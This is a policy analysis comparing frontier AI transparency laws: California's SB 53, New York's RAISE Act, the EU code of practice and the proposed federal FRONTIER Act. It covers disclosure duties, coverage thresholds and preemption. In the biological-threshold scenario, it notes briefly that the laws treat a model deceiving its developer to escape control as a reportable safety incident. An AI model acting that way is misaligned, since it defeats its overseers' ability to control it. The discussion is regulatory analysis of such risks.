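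The weakness of this arrangement is that the president appoints the heads of all these departments and can dismiss them. If the White House wants to punish a company, the department heads may all vote the same way, and three agencies would then protect the company no better than one. Leicht would therefore put some of the authority outside the executive branch. He concedes that none of this would stop a government determined to abuse its power, but he doesn't think most officials are like that, and many of them don't want to regulate AI in the first place.

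Leicht and Hashim disagree about timing. Leicht would pass the FRONTIER Act soon, even if a later bill might be better, because the executive is accumulating power in the meantime and legislatures that act in a panic tend to give it more. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. Hashim also prefers the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft, but he fears that a weak federal law would use up the political opportunity and prevent a stronger one, just as the risks are growing.

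## What a transparency rule makes a company disclose

In a 2024 article in Time, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four transparency measures, covering new capabilities, model behaviour, safety arguments and whistleblowers. They wrote that governments could require these measures or companies could adopt them voluntarily, and that each would do some good without the others.

Two American states and the European Union have since adopted rules that cover some of the same ground. California's SB 53 has been in the state's code since January 1, 2026, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of the most advanced models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way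 to meet them. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). All three laws put their heaviest duties on a small number of large developers.

### The case for making companies disclose

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars how California should govern frontier AI. Their team's response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), argued from the history of other industries that companies often know the most about the dangers of their products and have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about them. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for campaigns to make the evidence look uncertain. Lawsuits eventually forced them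 to share what they knew, decades into a public health crisis. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

The comparison is imperfect because AI companies often publicize the dangers of their own products. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their models might soon help non-experts make biological weapons. Outsiders mostly lack the evidence to judge such warnings, or they get it late. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document where developers usually report those results.

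Bommasani and colleagues cited an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. The average score was 31% for steps to reduce risks and 15% for the effects of their models after release. They thought companies could disclose much more without giving up real secrets, because the industry's practices were still immature and companies had already produced much of the information for their own use. They wanted most of this information to be public, not limited to officials, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice when a technology does harm.

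Bommasani and colleagues did not think disclosure was enough, so they recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which outsiders test companies' claims. Critics had warned of "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and change nothing else. SB 53 follows the recommendations on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers but does much less about verification. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped the requirement when they narrowed the bill to answer opponents, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

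### Notice that a capability exists

Under the first measure, a developer must tell the public as soon as it sees that a model has a major new capability, even if the model is still in development. It must report what the model can do, but not how it gained the ability. For example, a notice might state that a model can now find serious flaws in widely used software without human help, but leave out the data and training involved. Nobody judges the notice, and the company doesn't have to stop or change anything. But other people can start preparing. Software companies could check their code before the model comes out, and legislators could ask whether existing law covers the danger.

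Leaving out the method is meant to protect competition and the incentive to innovate. Having to share ideas would hurt a newcomer with one good idea more than it would hurt Google, which has many ideas and far more computing power to exploit other people's. A public notice also reaches every company at the same time, unlike the federal government's secret framework, which officials showed to selected developers.

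The protection is incomplete, because just knowing that something is possible helps researchers a lot. A rival that had given up on an approach might try it again after reading the notice. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that the government's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) could publish the notice without naming the company, but there are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess which one it was. Anonymity would also keep the public from checking whether the company is following its own safety plan.

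*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Brass and several colleagues, suggests other ways to make reporting less risky for companies. Different recipients would get different amounts of detail, and regulators would remove the company's name only from information that could damage its reputation. A law could also protect companies from liability arising from what they report. This protection would encourage candour, but if badly drafted, it could let a company escape responsibility for a danger by reporting it.

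None of the three enacted rules requires immediate public notice of a capability. An earlier draft of SB 53 came closer. According to another analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have required developers to report capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. The final law requires developers to disclose only a summary of their risk assessment results, and only when they release the model.

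The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's code of practice that deals with the most dangerous risks. A company that signs the code has to divide each major risk into levels and estimate when one of its models will first exceed the highest level they have reached so far. It sends these estimates and its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most advanced models. Companies must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of these advanced models. The Commission may therefore know roughly what is coming, but the code doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

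### The model specification

The second measure is a public document that sets out the goals and principles a company trains its models to follow. OpenAI had already published one, the 2024 Model Spec. Anthropic had published the "constitution" it uses in training and Claude's system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before the user types anything. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted law, industry standards or voluntary commitments to make such disclosure normal.

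Ball and Kokotajlo gave several reasons for making a model's specification public. If a model lectures users about politics, those users can check the specification to see whether the company intended this or something went wrong in training. Researchers can collect and study the unintended cases. Outsiders may also find mistakes in the specification itself, as they do in open-source code. But Ball and Kokotajlo cared most about democratic rights. They argued that as AI becomes part of the economy and the government, people deserve to know what principles companies are training it to follow.

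This measure matters a lot for the concentration test because an honest specification would show whether a model gives priority to instructions from its developer, a government or its user. Kokotajlo's worry about obedient AI systems controlled by a few people is partly about that order of priority. But the measure gives nobody the authority to order a change. If a company announced that its model would steer users toward the company's own products, it would face only the anger of customers and journalists, unless the behaviour broke another law.

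Neither American statute requires such a document. Developers in California must publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it, and New York will require the same. These are mostly rules for customers, and they reveal little about what the model will do when its developer and user want different things.

The EU code is much closer to the proposal. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, a company must give the AI Office its system prompt and a specification that covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different kinds of instructions and which topics it should refuse to discuss. The company may also have to publish a summary, but the summary doesn't need to include the specification. A company can therefore comply by linking to a public specification, as OpenAI presumably would, or by submitting a secret one.

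### The safety case

A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm. For biological weapons, a developer might argue that the model has too little knowledge to help anyone, and support this with tests of that knowledge. Or the developer might argue that the model has enough knowledge but its safeguards stop people from getting at it, and support this with failed attempts to get round the safeguards.

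Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish these arguments even for models they use only internally. Ideally, a company would explain how its model will pursue the goals the company intended, or at least why it won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could remove sensitive details from the public version. Scientists could then point out mistakes, but a company wouldn't need a regulator to accept its argument before going ahead.

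California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large developer to publish two kinds of document. The first is a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above them, protection against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer sets the thresholds itself. The second is a transparency report for each new model, which summarizes the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

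These summaries fall short of a safety case because a company can report that a model scored 40% on a biology test without explaining why that score makes the model safe to release. When OpenAI published its biological tests of an earlier model, o1-preview, an independent analyst quoted by Transformer could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either.

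Companies that follow the EU code must justify in detail, in their Model Report, why they consider the risks acceptable. The justification must include the safety margin and describe foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The report must also explain how the company made its decision and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples let a reader see, for instance, whether a model failed a question because it couldn't answer or because the test software cut it off.

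Companies therefore give the fullest version of their safety case to an EU office in Brussels, and the public gets the less detailed American version. The EU code has companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. American legislators would have some trouble requiring companies to publish the justification they give the EU. Bommasani and colleagues noted that under the First Amendment, courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, and an argument that a model is safe enough may be neither.

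California and the EU treat a weak safety case differently. California can penalize a large developer for failing to publish a required document, for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or for breaking its own framework. An honest framework with weak promises is probably legal. The developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the EU, the AI Office can reject the company's reasoning and demand changes.

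New York may eventually go further than California on this point. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), a bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would set minimum standards for what large developers put in their frameworks, turning part of a disclosure law into a law about how companies must behave.

### Whistleblower protection

For the fourth measure, Ball and Kokotajlo wanted to start with the final version of SB 1047, whose employee protections they considered close to ideal.

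SB 53 protects covered employees of frontier developers who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

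Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that most whistleblower laws may not cover the release of a model in breach of the company's own safety policy, because the release may not break any law. SB 53 fills this gap for large developers by making it illegal for them to break their published frameworks. But its special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Others have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protections also don't cover statements to the press, so they apparently would not have outlawed every part of the exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign.

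Whistleblower protections and third-party audits were removed from New York's law before it was final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU has a general directive on whistleblowers, but the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought it left gaps and asked the AI Office to set up a separate channel for reports about AI.

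### What companies may withhold

California lets developers redact published documents without approval where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. New York copied these provisions almost word for word. Neither statute expressly entitles the state to read the full version, though an attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

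Companies have an incentive to call embarrassing facts trade secrets. To tell the two apart, Bommasani and colleagues sensibly suggested asking whether competitors already know the information, because a company loses little by publishing it if they do. By that standard, a company would find it hard to justify hiding the general design of a well-known safety test. An unreleased model's abilities are a harder case, because competitors usually don't know about them. For security, Bommasani and colleagues would publish general information about risks but give the details of a specific flaw first to the people who can fix it.

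The EU takes nearly the opposite approach. Companies that sign the code give the AI Office their frameworks and Model Reports in full, except where a national security law requires redactions. The AI Office may also learn about methods, which Ball and Kokotajlo deliberately left out. The code's examples of relevant information include new ways of improving a model's abilities, more efficient designs and better training techniques. A company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

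This information could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, so the companies depend on the AI Office to keep it secret. If the Office does, the rule doesn't weaken any company's competitive position, but smaller rivals and the public learn almost nothing because they can't read the documents. Ball and Kokotajlo's narrower disclosure would give officials less information but would make more information public.

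California and New York also keep some reports confidential. Large developers must send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Both states exempt these summaries, and reports of safety incidents, from their freedom of information laws. The public will get annual reports with anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. If only one incident happens in a year, the report may contain very little.

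### Why there is no approval step

Anthropic made promises to the Commerce Department in June 2026 to get Fable 5 back on the market. SB 53 gives officials no such bargaining power, because a developer can publish its transparency report and release the model on the same day. California's emergency office receives the confidential reports but does not approve releases, so it cannot delay an approval or trade one for a favour.

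Disclosure also leaves fewer questions to an official's judgment. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework and whether it covers the ten required topics. The attorney general still has to decide whether a statement was misleading or a company broke a vague promise, but only a court can impose the penalty. Legislators also made SB 53 harder for officials to abuse by removing the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, another department makes recommendations to the legislature.

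The three rules differ most in what officials can do with a disclosure they dislike.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Main documents | Safety framework; report on each new model; summaries of internal-use risk | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Safety framework; Model Report with specification and safety justification |
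| Who receives them | Public, except internal-use summaries, which go to the Office of Emergency Services | Public, except internal-use summaries, which go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office; public summaries where necessary |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
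| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to demand changes | None over the model or the framework's policies | None over the model; can add reporting duties | Can require corrective measures, including a recall |

A company with $20 billion in revenue would risk a penalty of $1 million for a violation in California and up to $600 million in the EU.

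Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act in 2026 to align it with California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. The act still requires registration, the rung above disclosure on the ladder. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the new office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. This differs from licensing because the law doesn't let the office refuse a statement on the grounds that a model seems dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

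The New York office has more discretion than California's. It decides what form the statement takes, and it can make rules that require more reporting or publication if it thinks they would help safety and transparency. A California developer can choose its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, whereas a New York developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the usual three-month schedule. Officials could use these powers to burden a company, but not to keep its model off the market.

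The EU has gone well beyond a transparency rule. A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but the office can demand information, test the model itself and require the company to reduce the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls among the office's powers. A company that disagrees with the office about whether a risk is acceptable can therefore lose its product after release. The Code of Practice lets a company submit its full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, so an official who disliked a company could refuse it the extra time.

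There is little sign so far of aggressive enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a Commission official as saying that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies. The office may not have the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found its planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. A small staff makes abuse less likely in practice, but it also means the office may not read the documents it collects very carefully.

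The rules overlap enough for companies to reuse much of their work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on both the EU code and SB 53 for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A newcomer could start from this kind of template instead of paying lawyers to write a separate framework for each government.

### A model crosses a biological threshold

Suppose a large developer tests an unreleased model on February 1, 2027, and finds that it can give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon. In its published framework, the company defines this capability as a dangerous threshold and promises stronger safeguards for models that cross it. The company has signed the EU code and is also subject to both state laws. It starts using the model internally, spends three months on the safeguards, and releases the model in the EU and both states on April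 30.

| Date | What the public learns | What the states learn | What the AI Office learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 1 | The threshold and the promised safeguards | The same | The unredacted framework, a forecast of when a model might cross the threshold, and that this model is in development |
| February 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| February to April | Nothing | Perhaps a confidential summary about internal use | Perhaps a revised framework |
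| April 30 | A summary of the tests and their results, possibly with cuts | The same | The full justification and evidence, or an interim report |
| By about May 21 | Perhaps a summary of the EU report | Nothing new | The full report, if the company used the extra time |

Under Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure, the public would have learned about the model at the beginning of February, almost three months earlier than under SB 53. Hospitals and companies that make DNA to order could have used that time to prepare. But the first test might be wrong, and announcing the model would interest spies and thieves before its safeguards were ready. A short delay to confirm the result and secure the model would partly address these problems.

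The states learn nothing on February 1 because crossing a threshold is not a "critical safety incident" in either law. That term covers certain actual harms and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that seriously increases the danger. The quarterly summaries may not mention the result either. They cover risks from internal use, and the company could reasonably argue that the danger here comes from members of the public, who can't use the model yet.

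If a journalist asks whether a company's models could help someone make a biological weapon, the company can decline to answer. But a false answer could break California's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company gave it in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

It might also give the model to selected organisations before the public release, as companies do under the federal government's voluntary scheme. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the third party is mainly developing or evaluating it. The transparency report would then probably be due when those organisations received the model to protect their systems, so the public would find out before April 30.

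If the company decides the model is too dangerous to sell but keeps using it internally, neither state requires a transparency report on it, and the EU requires a Model Report only when a company puts a model on the market. The AI Office could still ask questions, and might have reason to if the forecast in the framework suggested that a dangerous model was due. The public would probably learn nothing unless the company volunteered the information or somebody leaked it. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, which covers models in development, would have required a notice and a redacted safety case.

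Suppose instead that the release goes ahead, and in June the company learns that somebody got round the safeguards and used the model to make a pathogen that killed one person. Under the EU code, it has 10 days to report its model's involvement in a death. California and New York may not require a report for a single death, because their laws cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which they define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars in damage. If the incident did count, the company would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York. It would also have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it found that more people were in imminent danger.

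## Which companies are covered, and by which governments

Disclosure laws apply to only some AI developers. Legislators usually decide which ones by setting a coverage threshold, an amount of computing, revenue or research spending above which the law applies. Thresholds exist mainly to spare newcomers the fixed costs of compliance until they can afford them. A published threshold also helps the law resist abuse by officials, because it gives them little say in which companies are covered.

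### Counting the computing

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act sets a lower line, 10^25, above which it presumes that a model belongs in the class with the heaviest duties. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and for a language model the total is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

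Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes during training. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. Developers choose both figures before training, so they know in advance whether they will cross the threshold.

The measure worked best when developers improved their models mainly by making training runs bigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how that changed. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before replying. It learned to do this through training that rewarded good answers. The model does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, but the computing this requires happens after training and doesn't count toward the threshold. A much smaller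 version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers. The small model may pick up much of the large one's ability, but the developer does not count the operations used to train the large one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count the computing it uses to generate training data, or the computing used in a run that failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, its total might never stop growing. Legislators could settle these questions, but each state might do so differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever counting method keeps them below the threshold.

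### Revenue, and lists kept by officials

SB 53 applies its main duties only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check and hard to hide, but this threshold misses a well-funded start-up that has sold nothing yet. A company that kept its best model for its own research, as Kokotajlo feared, might also earn little directly from that model.

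Officials could instead decide case by case. The European Commission can add a model below 10^25 to its list of the riskiest models based on factors such as its test results and number of users, which would cover a small but very capable model like o1-mini. It can also excuse a model above the line if the developer shows that the model does not pose the expected risks. That discretion would let officials excuse a European start-up while refusing an American rival on similar evidence, though there is no sign that they have done so.

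After the 2008 crisis, American financial regulators gained a similar power to name individual companies whose failure could endanger the economy and supervise them more strictly. They named the insurer MetLife in 2014. It sued, and in 2016 a judge threw out the decision, partly because the regulators had not considered what the listing would cost MetLife. A court can therefore correct a bad listing, but MetLife needed more than a year and an expensive legal team to win. GE Capital, also on the list, got itself removed in 2016 after selling most of its business.

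### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball wrote his paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, shortly before joining the White House. They wanted the law to cover companies instead of models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offered the number only as an illustration. They also took no position on what covered companies should have to do, which could range from disclosure to the kind of supervision that nuclear plants get.

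Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many dangers come from how a company behaves and not from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or overlook an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models as a team, each well below any computing threshold. They compare AI developers to banks, where one bad decision can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

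Covering companies rather than individual models would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer could report major new capabilities at regular intervals, wherever they appear, and keep a current specification for everything it offers the public. This approach, which is close to what Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024, would also cover unreleased models.

The proposal assumes that dangerous capabilities appear first at the companies that spend most. That is plausible, since frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies building them. But open models seem to be only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a company that spends far less may soon have a capability that a covered company has reported. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough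 if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. Leaving those developers out matters less for a disclosure rule than for other kinds of rule, because the public learns most from the first company to report a capability.

They also expect spending to change more slowly than technology and to be easier for generalist legislators to understand. This is probably right, and governments employ far more accountants than people who can audit a training run. But the same research may cost a newcomer more than it costs Google, and so bring the newcomer under the law sooner, because Google trains models on chips it designs itself, while a newcomer usually rents computing at a price that includes the provider's profit.

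Companies could try to avoid being covered by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that a sham would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. This is less convincing for a foreign developer whose accounts American regulators cannot inspect.

### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

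The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines all of these numerical measures. It applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer's duties then depend on its revenue and its AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
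|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A safety framework; an annual audit; registration and a fee; regular reports on internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill would cover only a "handful of companies" and leave start-ups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is mostly true of the upper tiers, but the bottom tier has no minimum size. A start-up in it would face the same maximum penalty as Google, $1 million per violation per day, for breaking a disclosure duty. A company with $50 million in annual revenue could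 lose a year's revenue over a single violation lasting 50 days.

The bottom tier may also include companies the sponsors did not intend to cover. The bill counts the original training run together with any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, if a small company downloads an open-weight model and trains it further for a week, the computing used to train the original counts toward the company's total. The sponsors probably meant only to stop a developer from splitting its own training into stages, and adding a sentence to make that clear would fix the problem.

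The affiliate rule needs a similar fix. The bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly.

Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not change the numbers to catch a small company that had annoyed them. They could still favour a company by raising a spending threshold slightly, because there are so few companies at the frontier that this might exempt exactly one. The favour would be conspicuous, since officials would have to invite public comment, publish the rule and wait at least 180 days. However, the ban on lowering thresholds could reduce safety, because if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, only Congress can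 bring them under the law.

### Three invented developers

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all sell AI models in California and the EU. Alder is a large, established company. Birch is a start-up that relies on investors' money. Cedar sells a popular model that it trained cheaply, partly on other models' answers. The research spending in the table is also an assumption, and each company's revenue and spending have stayed about the same for three years.

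| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3×10^26 FLOP | 2×10^26 FLOP | 5×10^25 FLOP |
| Annual revenue | $30 billion | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Annual AI research spending | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $600 million |
| SB 53 | All duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| EU AI Act and code | Duties for the riskiest models | Duties for the riskiest models | Duties for the riskiest models |
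| Spending rule, $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Large | Not covered |

Every rule covers Alder. Under SB 53, Birch has to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use. That exemption is generous for a company that can spend $1.5 billion a year on research. The FRONTIER Act mostly corrects this because its revenue test for large developers is low. But if Birch had earned nothing until last year, its three-year revenue would be exactly $50 million, and it would fall into the bottom tier despite having spent $4.5 billion.

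No American rule covers Cedar, though its model may be the second most capable of the three if it learned from a good enough teacher model. If Cedar spent $1.1 billion a year, Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it. The FRONTIER Act still would not, because it excludes developers below 10^26 operations regardless of spending. The EU covers Cedar because its threshold is a tenth of California's, but that threshold must also bring in many models that are no longer near the frontier.

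Coverage depends heavily on whether legislators join their conditions with "and" or "or". SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use "and" for their upper tiers, which spares more newcomers but lets a company avoid coverage by falling below one threshold. A law that covered any developer with either 10^26 operations or $1 billion in annual research spending would cover Birch under both conditions, and would cover Cedar under one if it were slightly bigger. "Or" seems the better choice for a duty as cheap as publishing a safety framework, since a company that spends a billion dollars on research can afford to write one.

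### Staying just below the line

A company close to a threshold can save money by staying below it. France imposes many extra duties on employers once they have 50 employees, and unusually many of its firms have just under 50. AI developers have less reason to stay small if the law requires only disclosure. In the earlier hypothetical example, compliance cost $5 million a year, and no sensible company would give up $50 million in sales to save that much. It might, however, tell its accountants or engineers to count in whatever way keeps it under the threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn could happen with measures of computing.

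The FRONTIER Act counts spending over 36 months, so a company gains little by moving a purchase from December to January. But the bill counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI development spending. A company that has spent $980 million in three years could become a large developer by spending another $20 million on safety tests. Congress could exclude this spending without lowering the total much, since a developer near the threshold spends most of its money on other things.

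Some companies may want to be covered. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run most of the scheme, would have to publish a list of registered large developers. A hospital choosing a supplier might treat the list as a mark of quality, even though registration shows only that a company filed a form and paid a fee. Officials might also routinely consult listed companies when writing the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These benefits are speculative, and the bill does not entitle listed companies to better access to models, contracts or officials. MetLife and GE Capital plainly did not think the prestige of being on an official list was worth the supervision. A simple precaution would be to let smaller developers volunteer for the same audit and appear on the same list.

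### One regulator or several

By mid-2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier safety laws. Each new law adds fixed costs, so a single national rule would be better for limiting concentration. The White House made a different argument for a national rule in March 2026, saying that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

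A single federal regulator looks worse on the abuse test than several state regulators. If it is captured or vindictive, no other office can set a different standard. Suppose every regulator has a 5% chance of abusing its power and a 30% chance of capture by the companies it regulates. With three independent regulators, the chance that companies capture all of them falls from 30% to under 3%, but the chance that at least one regulator abuses its power rises from 5% to 14%. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of having several state regulators, because the same companies lobby in all the states, so the regulators are not really independent. On the other hand, an abusive state official can sue and seek a fine under these laws, whereas federal officials have shown that they can take a model off the market.

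The burden of complying with several state laws is also easy to overstate for frontier developers. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a company can meet both states' incident-reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Differences would matter more if states counted computation differently, so that the same model was covered in some states but not others.

### What Congress would take from the states

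Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. An earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower version in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they released on June 4, 2026.

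The bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but allowed laws about how people use AI. It would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the new federal standards in place of their own states' laws.

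Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. LawAI thought the draft was the best federal attempt so far but should not pass as written. It wanted the draft to displace fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers. DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a law firm's briefing, noted that many state AI laws would survive, including those on companion chatbots.

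On July 23 the sponsors introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would displace state law on only three subjects, all related to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits or verifies them, and which incidents they report. California's whistleblower protections would apparently survive, because they are not on the list. But the preemption has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law to return these subjects to the states.

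The clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but a court might decide that SB 53 isn't new because it is already in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, but judges do not have to follow it.

Cedar's position is even less clear. The federal bill doesn't cover Cedar, but its preemption clause protects every company that builds an AI model, so it might still stop California from regulating Cedar. However, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier* developer's model, and Cedar is not a frontier developer. A state could therefore argue that its disclosure rules for Cedar have nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. A duty to report incidents would be harder to defend, because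 that part of the preemption clause refers to incidents involving any AI model. Congress could avoid this dispute by preempting state law only for companies that have an equivalent federal duty.

### The power that moves to Washington

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a good deal of power. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security, who writes the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licenses the verification organisations and can raise the coverage thresholds. The Secretary can also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and, in an emergency, can take effect before the company can respond. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new written finding.

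The bill includes some of the safeguards that Anthropic lacked in June. A company given an emergency order could get a hearing and see the evidence against it, and the Secretary would have to justify the order. These orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would help prevent improvised orders, but an official could still use export controls and cite a different danger.

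Judicial review is the bill's weakest part. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could block a provisional one only on a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A company's claim that it was being punished for criticising the president might not fit that exception. Anthropic got its first injunction in the Pentagon case 17 days after it sued. Under this bill, it could have lost 45 days of sales before a judge could consider any objection outside the exception.

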